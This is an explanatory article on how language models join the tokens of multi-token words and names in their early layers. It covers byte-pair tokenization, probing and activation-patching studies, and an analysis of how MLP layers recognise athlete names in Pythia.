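# Multi-token entity names and detokenization in the early layers of language models

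## Why names reach a language model in pieces

Detokenization is how a language model combines several tokens into an internal representation of the word or name they spell. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from the model's fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, but most names are split into several. "Eiffel Tower" can be split into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", none of which means the tower by itself. Models that receive the name this way can still complete a sentence about the city the tower stands in, so they must combine the pieces somewhere between input and output. Most research places this step in the early layers of the network, at the position of the name's last token. The evidence comes mainly from small and mid-sized open models, whose internal activations anyone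 can inspect.

### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The usual way to build its vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled anything outside it badly. Names were a good part of this problem. Among 100 rare words from their German training data, the researchers counted 56 compounds and 21 names.

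The algorithm starts from single characters, plus a marker for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. Sennrich and colleagues supply a toy dictionary in which "newest" occurs six times, "low" five times, "widest" three times and "lower" twice. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, more than almost any other (two pairs tie with it), so the first merge produces "es". The following merges produce "est", then "est" with the end marker attached, then "lo" and "low". Ten merges leave the four words as follows, with the end marker omitted:

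| Word | Occurrences | Symbols after ten merges |
|---|---|---|
| newest | 6 | newest |
| low | 5 | low |
| widest | 3 | wi, d, est |
| lower | 2 | low, e, r |

The two frequent words are now single symbols, and the two rare ones are still in pieces. The algorithm merges by frequency and ignores meaning, so it produced the suffix "est" only because those letters often occur together. With enough further merges, "widest" and "lower" would become single symbols too, but a real vocabulary has a size limit, about 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3. Most names are too rare to be merged into one token before the vocabulary reaches its limit. Sennrich and colleagues' version also never merges across a word boundary, so "Space Needle" takes at least two tokens no matter how often it appears in the training text.

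The tokenizer segments new text by splitting each word into characters and applying the learned merges. The result is the canonical segmentation, the one the model's tokenizer produces by default. Other segmentations of the same string usually exist. In the toy example, "newest" could also be split into "new" and "est", or into single letters, because the smaller symbols remain in the vocabulary.

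Canonical segmentations can look arbitrary. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so neither "north" nor "east" is kept whole. It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, "Hawai" and "i", but lower-case "hawaii" into four, "ha", "w", "ai" and "i". The algorithm treats "H" and "h" as unrelated symbols, so merges that depend on the capital don't apply to the lower-case spelling. Sennrich and colleagues had already met a similar problem. With separate vocabularies for two languages, the same name could be split differently in each, which made it harder for the network to match the two versions. They tried a joint vocabulary partly for that reason.

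Most entity names take more than one token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, counted tokens in CoNLL-2003, a standard benchmark for finding names in text, using the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models. In the test set, 87% of entity mentions take two or more tokens. The median is three, and some mentions take eight to twelve. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary would presumably keep more names whole, so the exact share is specific to this dataset and tokenizer. Morand and colleagues also note that more frequent names naturally tend to have fewer tokens. For example, "France" is one token, while "Mandelbrot" is four ("Mand", "el", "bro", "t"). Comparing short names with long ones therefore risks comparing well-known names with obscure ones.

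### One name inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that carry one vector (a list of numbers) per token through a stack of layers. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the tokenizer splits the name into "Space", "Need" and "le". The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector it learned in training. The embedding depends only on the token, so "Need" has the same embedding here as in "Need help?". GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that many of these studies use, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

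From there the vector at each position grows by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the term residual stream for this running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a standard layer as

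$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and where they leave out a rescaling step for simplicity. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For the current position $i$, each head computes a weight for every position from the start of the text up to $i$, and these weights add up to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of what it extracts from those positions to the stream at $i$. Positions after $i$ receive no weight, because the model is trained to predict the next token and could otherwise copy it from the text. The MLP works on one position at a time. It projects the vector into a much larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function,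 and projects the result back.

At the "Space" token in "The Space Needle", the model has only "The Space", and the text could continue with "Space Jam" or "Space Station". The name is still ambiguous at "Need". The position of "le" is the first from which attention can reach the whole name. It is also the last subject token, where the subject is the entity that a factual prompt asks about. Several studies of factual recall have found that information about the subject collects at this position, a process often called subject enrichment. The last token is not always needed to identify the entity. Feucht and colleagues observe that "The", "E" and "iff" may already be enough for a model to identify the Eiffel Tower, if the name is frequent and the context helps.

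An MLP at "le" cannot respond to the combination "Space Needle" until an attention head has brought over information about the earlier pieces. In GPT-2, the first MLP runs after the first attention step, so it can use that information. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP depends only on the current token, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. Pythia's second layer is therefore the earliest at which an MLP could recognise a multi-token name.

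Most experiments on what happens next use facts written as triples of subject, relation and object $(s, r, o)$. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives the example of Paris, "is located in" and France. The prompt states the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. The order of subject and object matters when editing a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced a method for changing a single fact inside a model, reports that its edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

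### Linear probes and activation patching

Much of the evidence about these internal vectors comes from two techniques. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a vector $h$. It computes $Wh + b$ and converts the result into a prediction. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples without changing the language model. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify the token at or near a vector's position. Given the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars", one probe is trained to predict "Wars" and another to predict the token before it, "Star". They fitted these probes on 428,000 tokens of text, with a separate probe for each layer and each distance, from three tokens back to one token ahead.

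If a probe succeeds, a linear map can extract the information from the vector, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues warn that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or that the probe may have picked up on something that merely correlates with the property. One safeguard is to fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If the probes scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the result would show very little.

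A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be gone or may be encoded in a form too complicated for a linear classifier. This ambiguity applies to token erasure, the finding that linear probes largely fail to recover a name's tokens from the vector at its last token.

Activation patching tests causes directly by copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two landmarks. The model first processes "The Louvre is in", and its activations are saved. It then processes "The Colosseum is in", but with one activation, such as the output of a single MLP layer, replaced by the saved version. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark that the rest of the model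 uses. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that information affects the output.

The map shows only what differs between the two prompts. The same procedure would locate the language of the prompt if the source were "Il Colosseo è dentro", or the relation if one prompt used "in the city of" and the other "in the country of". The map does not show components that treat both prompts alike, and the results hold only for the kind of prompts in the experiment.

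The result also depends on whether the experiment restores components or corrupts them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, which happens to use a multi-token name, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a small circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". To test whether a component is sufficient, an experimenter can start from a run on random words and restore one component at a time from the correct run. Restoring only the head's output or only "Peace" has no effect, because the neuron needs both. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", so the experimenter would conclude that the neuron alone is responsible. To test whether a component is necessary, the experimenter can instead start from the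 correct run and corrupt one component at a time, and corrupting any of them makes the completion fail. Any mechanism that needs all the pieces of a name has this structure, so an experiment that only restores single components could easily overlook the heads that copied the pieces.

Corrupting can also miss important components, because models often contain backups that become active when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to six billion parameters, that changing how the output is measured or how the input is corrupted could lead to different conclusions. It recommends swapping in other tokens rather than adding random noise to the embeddings. Such swaps are simplest when both names have the same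 number of tokens, because every position in one prompt then has a counterpart in the other. Single-token names are convenient for this, and Morand and colleagues note that earlier work has largely relied on them.

### Where the term "detokenization" comes from

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to Elhage's group at Anthropic, who introduced it in 2022. The group used it to describe how the early layers of their models seemed to map multi-token and compound words to something closer to a meaning. Their evidence came from individual neurons, including some that responded to "Libertarian", which reached the model as "Libert" and "arian". (GPT-2's tokenizer splits the word one letter earlier.) They also found neurons near the output that appeared to do the reverse, including one that was active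 on "st" and promoted "rag" as the next piece of "straggler".

Lad and colleagues used "detokenization" as the name for the first of four proposed stages of inference. They deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the predictions with those of the intact models. The models were robust to changes in the middle layers, and across the interventions they kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, severely damaged their predictions. From this and other measurements, the researchers proposed that detokenization is followed by "feature engineering", in which the model builds a richer description of each token in its context, then "prediction ensembling", in which many components jointly turn that description into candidate next tokens, and finally "residual sharpening",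 which removes what no longer helps the prediction.

The severe damage caused by removing the first layer is weak evidence for detokenization in particular. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, and a model without it would presumably fail on single-token words too. Their attention measurements are more relevant. Early layers give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do. Joining the pieces of a name would require this, but the same pattern could equally serve grammar. They also caution that the stages overlap, that their figures average over many kinds of token, and that specific cases such as factual recall probably develop differently. The last caution applies to names in factual prompts.

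Later work has kept the general idea but divided the stages differently. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a newer three-stage scheme in which layers first mix information across tokens, then compress it, then refine the prediction. It adds that in Llama-type models heavy mixing can also occur in the middle layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching on paired prompts to locate detokenization more precisely. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found that English detokenization happens at layer 1, in two steps. The same two steps appear in twelve models from eight families, but the depth varies with how a model encodes position. It is one to five layers in models with rotary encoding, which builds relative distance into the attention computation, and five to ten in models that learn a separate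 vector for each position, such as GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter studied how fragments become words, and a name that consists of several words may not be assembled at the same depth.

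## How attention and MLP layers join the pieces

In Busigin and Pinter's account of detokenization, attention carries information about the earlier pieces to the last token, and an MLP then combines it with the piece already there. They studied ordinary words instead of names because many words can reach the model either whole or in pieces, which allows the two versions to be compared.

### Measuring whether a split word has come together

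"Poor" is a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, but "po" and "or" are tokens too. An experimenter can therefore bypass the tokenizer and enter the word as "po|or". If the model joins the pieces successfully, the vector at "or" should end up close to the vector that "poor" produces as one token. Busigin and Pinter measure this with what they call canonicity, the cosine similarity between the two vectors near the end of the network:

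$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h^{\text{split}}_{n-2} \cdot h^{\text{whole}}_{n-2}}{\lVert h^{\text{split}}_{n-2}\rVert \, \lVert h^{\text{whole}}_{n-2}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Here $n$ is the number of layers, so in Llama 2 7B, which has 32, they measure at layer 30. They chose this depth because canonicity there best predicted how similarly the model continued the text after the split word and after the whole one. The final layer reshapes the stream for next-token prediction, and the match becomes worse.

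Canonicity varies a lot, even between splits of the same word. When "shown" is split as "sh|own", its canonicity is 0.96, and the most likely next token is "in", the same as after the whole word. The split "show|n" looks more sensible, but its canonicity is only 0.29, and the most likely next token is "ights", as if the "n" were the start of "nights". Among all two-token splits in Llama 2, the top fifth by canonicity averaged 0.97, and the model's top prediction matched the one after the whole word 78% of the time. The bottom fifth averaged 0.65 and matched 24% of the time. A split word has a similarity of a little over 0.4 even to a different word that shares one of its tokens, so in practice the scale doesn't start at zero.

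### Word pairs that separate attention from the MLP

To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter patched activations from a run with a split that works into a run with one that fails. They collected about 12,700 pairs of these splits for Llama 2, each with canonicities that differ by at least 0.3.

In about half of the pairs, both words end in the same token, as with "po|or", which works, and "err|or", which fails. Both runs have the embedding of "or" at the last position, so the two streams can differ there only in what attention brings over from the first token. Busigin and Pinter copied the layer 1 attention output at "or" from the "po|or" run into the "err|or" run, and measured how far the result moved towards the single token "poor". (Researchers in this field usually number layers from zero, which would make layer 1 the second layer.) Across these pairs, the similarity to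 the target word averaged 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with it, and 0.91 in the working run, so patching this one activation closed 53% of the gap.

In the other half, both words begin with the same token, such as "fo". Attention therefore moves almost the same information to the last position in both runs. Its layer 1 outputs there have a cosine similarity of 0.948 within a pair, compared with 0.739 for words that begin differently. The last token and how the MLP processes it distinguish the two words. Patching the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

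The patches changed the model's predictions as well as its vectors. With the attention patch, the top next token matched the one after the target word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%, compared with 60.4% for the working split. Inserting the same kind of activation from an unrelated word had almost no effect (3.9%), so the improvement depends on which token attention reads.

Three of the layer's 32 heads carry most of the attention signal, and one of them, head 27, closes 17% of the gap by itself. Head 27's output has a cosine similarity of 0.998 between words that share a first token and 0.144 between words that don't, so it depends almost entirely on which token came first. The effect is fairly specific to word fragments. When Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split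 words on the same measure.

The evidence for the MLP's part is less direct. When two words share a first token but end differently, the MLP's output would differ even if it processed only the last token, so the 53% does not by itself show that the MLP combines anything. Removing the layer 1 MLP's output lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, but this also removes whatever the MLP does with the last token alone, and it leaves a good part of the representation intact. The timing is more convincing. In all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the MLPs that matter most are in the layers where attention reads the first token or just after them, never before. One would expect this order if the MLP needs the signal from attention.

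### Does the MLP compose the word or look it up?

An MLP might turn "po" and "or" into "poor" by looking the word up, with some neurons detecting the combination and adding a stored representation to the residual stream. Or it could compose the word by applying a general transformation to whatever pair of signals arrives. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) favours lookup. Busigin and Pinter argue for composition because the result changes gradually as they scale the attention signal, whereas retrieval of a stored entry would presumably switch on at some threshold.

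The smooth curve is weak evidence against lookup. The neurons in Llama 2's MLPs respond in a graded way, so a stored entry would also fade in and out as its input became stronger or weaker. A word might also depend on many neurons with different thresholds, and their sum would look smooth even if each one switched abruptly. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors to form a word and can store the same word in more than one layer, which is also compatible with a smooth curve.

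A better argument for composition is that the splits are artificial. Llama 2's tokenizer normally turns "poor" into one token, so the model has presumably rarely seen the word split into "po" and "or". It had little chance to memorise that pair, yet it still recovers the word. This is not decisive, because the MLP could store entries by spelling, which the embeddings of "po" and "or" may partly encode. Failures such as "show|n" also suggest that whatever transformation the model applies is not very general.

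In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) compared the vectors of whole words with the summed vectors of their pieces. They took 3,432 English words that exist as one token and can also be split into two. They ran each word and each of its pieces through a model separately, added the vectors of the two pieces, and fitted a rotation on 80% of the words to map these sums onto the whole-word vectors. On the remaining words, they tested whether each rotated sum was closest to the correct word's vector.

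Simple addition worked well in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, even in late layers. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5, it worked in early layers but less well in later ones. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked only moderately, and only at the embedding layer, which Peng and colleagues interpret as a sign of non-linear composition or memorisation. The Llama models did much better in their middle layers when both pieces were in the same input, so that attention could connect them. This agrees with the two-step account, but it doesn't show what the MLP does in the second step.

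Addition also worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for root words such as "progress". Most names, like root words, lack meaningful parts. Nothing about the mathematician Mandelbrot follows from "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", so a model may still have to memorise what a name refers to, even if it builds the meanings of many ordinary words from their parts.

### Words in more than two pieces

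Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six tokens, using pairs of words that differ only in the first token, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They patched the entire residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed at least 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words, and layer 6 for six-token words, which is still within the first fifth of the network. The third token therefore added about three layers, and the next three together added only one.

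Distance from the last token matters as well as length. In 4,609 pairs of three-token words that differed only in the middle token, the patch reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5. The middle token is one position closer to the end, so its information has a shorter distance to travel.

Attention could carry "ant" to "tion" in a single step, since a head can read from any earlier position. To test whether the middle tokens help, Busigin and Pinter reversed the patch, copying the stream at a middle position from the failing run into the working one. That position holds the same token in both runs, so any damage at the end of the word must come from losing information that the position had gathered from the first token. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later with each step away from the first token. The signal therefore seems to travel partly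 from one token to the next.

Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In the five-token words, the joint loss was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from corrupting each position separately, so the relays partly compensate for one another. This would also explain why extra tokens add so little depth, since a longer word has more parallel routes. Because the corruption affects one layer at a time, these figures probably understate how much information is relayed through the middle positions. They are still consistent with the last token reading much of its information directly from the first.

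Longer words can also be harder to recover from single letters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models text one character at a time. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five vocabulary entries that best matched one of the vectors inside the model. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but 39% of those with five or more letters. The rate fell from 89% to 72% in Llama 3.2 and barely fell in Gemma 2.

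### Why some models need more layers

The twelve models range from 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the number of layers they need to join the pieces varies with their positional encoding. The figures below show the first layer at which patching the residual stream at the last token closes 80% of the gap.

| Positional encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
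| Rotary | GPT-J 6B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

ALiBi lowers attention in proportion to distance, so, like rotary encoding, it gives the model direct access to relative position. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, is close to the rotary models for two-token words but as slow as the slowest learned-encoding model for four-token words.

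Among the properties that Busigin and Pinter compared, only positional encoding separates the fast models from the slow ones. GPT-J and OPT 6.7B have the same width, the same tokenizer and nearly the same number of parameters. But GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, needs one layer for a two-token word, while OPT, which uses learned position vectors, needs ten. Training data doesn't explain the split, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the same dataset, yet GPT-J is fast and GPT-Neo is slow. However, these models weren't built as a controlled experiment, and with only twelve of them, several from the same families, the difference could have another cause.

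Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can single out the previous token at once, whereas a model with learned absolute vectors must first work out which positions are adjacent. They have not tested this explanation. *Round and Round We Go!*, a theoretical study of rotary encoding, supports half of it. For each position, an attention head computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, and the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ determines how much attention $i$ gives to $j$. Rotary encoding rotates both vectors by an angle proportional to their position. If $R$ is the rotation for one step, the dot product becomes

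$$(R^i q_i)^\top (R^j k_j) = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

which depends on the positions only through the distance $j-i$. Suppose a head uses the same query $q$ everywhere and the key $k = Rq$. The score is then $q^\top R^{\,j-i+1} q$, which is largest when the rotation disappears, at $j = i-1$. Making the vectors longer sharpens this peak, so the head can put nearly all of its attention on the previous token, whatever that token is. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) includes a proof of this result and describes a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B, with a very similar construction.

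The same study proves that a head with no positional encoding cannot do this. It does not prove anything similar for learned position vectors, so the other half of the explanation, that models that use them need several layers to find the neighbouring token, is still a conjecture.

### Evidence from GPT-2's attention weights

Kamoda and colleagues examined the attention step without running a model at all. They analysed the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and asked which tokens its weights make it attend to. The stream at position $i$ enters this layer as the token embedding $e_i$ plus a learned position vector $p_i$, divided by their joint standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For one head, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ therefore expands into six terms:

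$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ combine the head's learned weights for queries and keys. The equation omits terms that are the same for every $j$, because they don't affect the attention weights. The first term, $e_i W e_j^\top$, measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of position. Two of the others, $p_i W p_j^\top$ and $b\,p_j^\top$, depend on position, and token identity affects them only through the rescaling.

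For each current token, the token term ranks all 50,257 entries in the vocabulary as possible predecessors. In head 7, the two highest-ranked entries for "iens" are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The top entry is "Tok" for "yo", "Albert" for "Einstein" and "North" for "Korea", and the top entries for "Jackson" include "Michael", "Peter", "Jesse" and "Janet". Several of these pairs form names made of whole words, which the experiments with split words don't cover.

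Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's ranking of token pairs identifies the pairs that are frequent in a large web corpus. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 11 scored 0.81, but four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5. Head 1, which scored 0.40, mainly attends to earlier copies of the current token, which does not help join different fragments.

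Together, the two position terms concentrate attention on the last few tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, much as in ALiBi, and the other oscillates but is also high nearby. When the researchers ran GPT-2 on real text as a check, head 7 behaved as predicted, but head 1 attended mostly to the current position because its token term outweighed the position terms. The term $b\,e_j^\top$ also had a large effect. In head 7 it increases attention to rare tokens, which presumably helps with the unusual fragments found in names.

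GPT-2's first layer already has these preferences, yet Busigin and Pinter find that GPT-2 joins words slowly. In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the stream at layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, compared with about 60% in Llama 2. The two results can both be right, because an attention score measures how strongly a head attends to a token and is a poor guide to how much the copied information will change the final representation. A preference for nearby tokens is also less specific than a preference for the previous one, so the signal may need several layers to build up. The pairs differ too, because "Albert Einstein" is common in training text while an artificially split word is not.

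Kamoda and colleagues point out that their decomposition relies on learned position vectors and on bias terms that newer models such as Llama 3 lack. A model that joins fragments should do so selectively, since a single-token word has no earlier pieces to collect, but analyzing the weights alone did not show how GPT-2 would turn off the collecting for such words.

### Local processing in ordinary text

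In Llama 2, some heads do seem to be selective. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) searched for the most influential heads on 1,000 sentences of web text and found several in the lower layers that take information from earlier pieces of the same word. These heads are among the most important in their layers when the current token continues a word, and unimportant otherwise. Heads that always read from the previous token are also important and may do part of the same work.

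Yang and colleagues tested whether such attention is necessary. They entered text letter by letter and blocked attention only among the letters of each original token. Blocking it from an early layer onwards sharply lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, while blocking it only in later layers did much less damage. Starting earlier also means blocking more layers, so this comparison exaggerates the importance of the early ones. A separate experiment avoided this problem by blocking attention in only the first five layers, which reduced the recovery of whole words in all three models. But the block, as they define it, also prevents each letter from attending to itself, which could cause some harm unrelated to joining.

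The interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran a more general test in *Fact Finding*, a series on how models recall facts that began with Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023). If early layers mostly process nearby tokens, removing distant tokens should hardly change those layers' output. The team took arbitrary prompts from the Pile, a large text dataset, and recorded the residual stream at a token. They then cut each prompt to its last few tokens, recorded the stream again, and measured the cosine similarity between the two recordings. Because residual streams share a large common component that would make any two look alike, the team subtracted the mean first.

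When the team cut the text to its last five tokens, the streams stayed much closer to the full-text streams in early layers than in later ones. The similarity fell gradually over about the first ten layers and then levelled off, apart from a rise in the final layer. The current token might have accounted for the early similarity by itself, so the team also removed everything except that token and a start-of-text marker. Similarity was then far lower, even after the first layer, which shows that early layers make substantial use of the preceding few tokens.

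The specialisation is only partial. Similarity stayed below 1 in the early layers, usually even with ten tokens of context, so some information from further back gets in from the start. It also fell gradually over the first ten layers, which means that distant context enters during those layers, not only after them. Google DeepMind also found large differences between tokens. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, similarity was extremely high for tokens made of letters, but clearly lower for punctuation and a short list of common words. The team suspects that fragments need joining before the model can do much else with them, whereas a word like "and" is ready for longer-range processing at once. Some punctuation marks may also hold a summary of the preceding clause. Both explanations are guesses, but the first fits what Busigin and Pinter found in split words.

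### Reading off success, and the problem of names

Because joining happens early, its outcome should be detectable long before the model makes a prediction. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a very simple probe. They averaged the vectors at the last token for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and for the fifth with the lowest, and used the direction from one average to the other,

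$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}} \rVert}$$

to score new words. At layer 2 of Llama 2, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words inside sentences. With shuffled labels it fell to chance. A probe fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on unseen words in sentences, but this transfer became worse in deeper layers, where the surrounding text changes the vector more. Across all twelve models the scores were 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and 0.86 to 0.99 in context.

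Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to flag badly split input before the model generates text. However, the scores come from the easiest cases, because they left out the middle 60% of splits, which a working system would also have to classify.

The more serious limitation for studying names is that canonicity can only be calculated for words that also have a single-token version. Most names don't have one, so there is no whole-word vector to compare with. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that proper names are among the words for which detokenization probably matters most, and that their method cannot show whether the same two steps apply to them. They also note that their measure would count a split word with low canonicity as a failure, even though the word might still have a usable representation in some other form.

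Names differ from the words in these experiments in ways that could change the mechanism. "Poor" rarely if ever appears as "po|or" in training, but a common name appears in the same pieces throughout, so the model has far more opportunity to memorise the combination. Many names also consist of several words. Layer 1 attention had little effect on pairs such as "the cat", and nobody has established whether "Space Needle" behaves more like those pairs or like the two halves of "poor". GPT-2's preference for "Albert" before "Einstein" suggests that early attention does connect the words of a name, but it doesn't show what the MLPs then do with them.

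## How MLP layers recognise a particular combination of tokens

Attention can bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", but the model must still identify what the combination refers to. Knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball doesn't tell us whether someone called Michael Duncan did. The MLP layers therefore have to respond to the pair of tokens, not just to each token separately.

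### Why a sum of token vectors cannot identify a name

Suppose the vector at the surname is the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. Any score that a linear map reads from it, such as a score $s$ for "plays basketball", is then also a sum of two parts, one for each token. It follows that

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

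because both sides contain the same four parts. If the two players both score above some threshold, at least one of the mixed-up names must score above it too.

A neuron can get around this with an AND gate, which Google DeepMind writes as ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1). Each "is" term equals 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. (Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoother function that behaves much the same.) This neuron is active for Michael Jordan only. To save neurons, a model might try to use the same one for both players, with the formula ReLU(is_Michael + is_Tim + is_Jordan + is_Duncan − 1). The outputs for the four names are:

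| Name | Neuron for Michael Jordan only | Neuron for both players |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so 0 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

The shared neuron detects "Michael or Tim" followed by "Jordan or Duncan", so it also fires for Tim Jordan. Different weights could stop it firing for Tim Jordan, but the input to the ReLU would still be a sum, so the equation above would still hold. The neuron would then have to fire more strongly for Michael Duncan than for either Michael Jordan or Tim Duncan.

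A model could keep names distinct by using one neuron for each, but it would soon run out of neurons. The five MLP layers that Google DeepMind studied in Pythia 2.8B have about 10,000 neurons each, and the team expects the model to store more than 50,000 facts. Many researchers therefore think that models use superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. The team chose athletes as a test case for how a model could do this without mixing up the names.

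### A reduced model of how Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

The study, published in December 2023 as part of the *Fact Finding* series, used about 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football. Each prompt gave one example about golf and then asked for the athlete's sport. Google DeepMind kept only athletes for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The team set the threshold that high to reduce the number of lucky guesses, though some could still get through.

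The team then simplified the model in stages, checking its accuracy after each. A later attention head reads the sport from the last token of the name, so they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights and the output weights for the three sports. Accuracy fell from 100%, which the filter guarantees, to 98%. Next they deleted the text before the name and removed the attention heads from layer 2 onwards. The remaining MLP layers still reached up to 94% accuracy, or 85% if the team stopped after layer 6.

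For names of exactly two tokens, the input to these layers could be reduced to a sum of the surname and a transformed copy of the first name, which attention in layers 0 and 1 adds. This was possible because Pythia's first MLP effectively acts as part of the embedding, the MLP in layer 1 matters little for this task, and fixing the attention weights at constant values reduced performance only slightly further. The two tokens end up in different parts of the vector space, so later layers can distinguish "Duncan" the surname from "Duncan" the first name.

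The five MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which the classifier picks the right sport for 86% of the athletes in the filtered set. A probe trained on the sum itself is right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some names probably contain a token distinctive enough to identify the sport, but for most names the MLPs have to recognise the combination of tokens.

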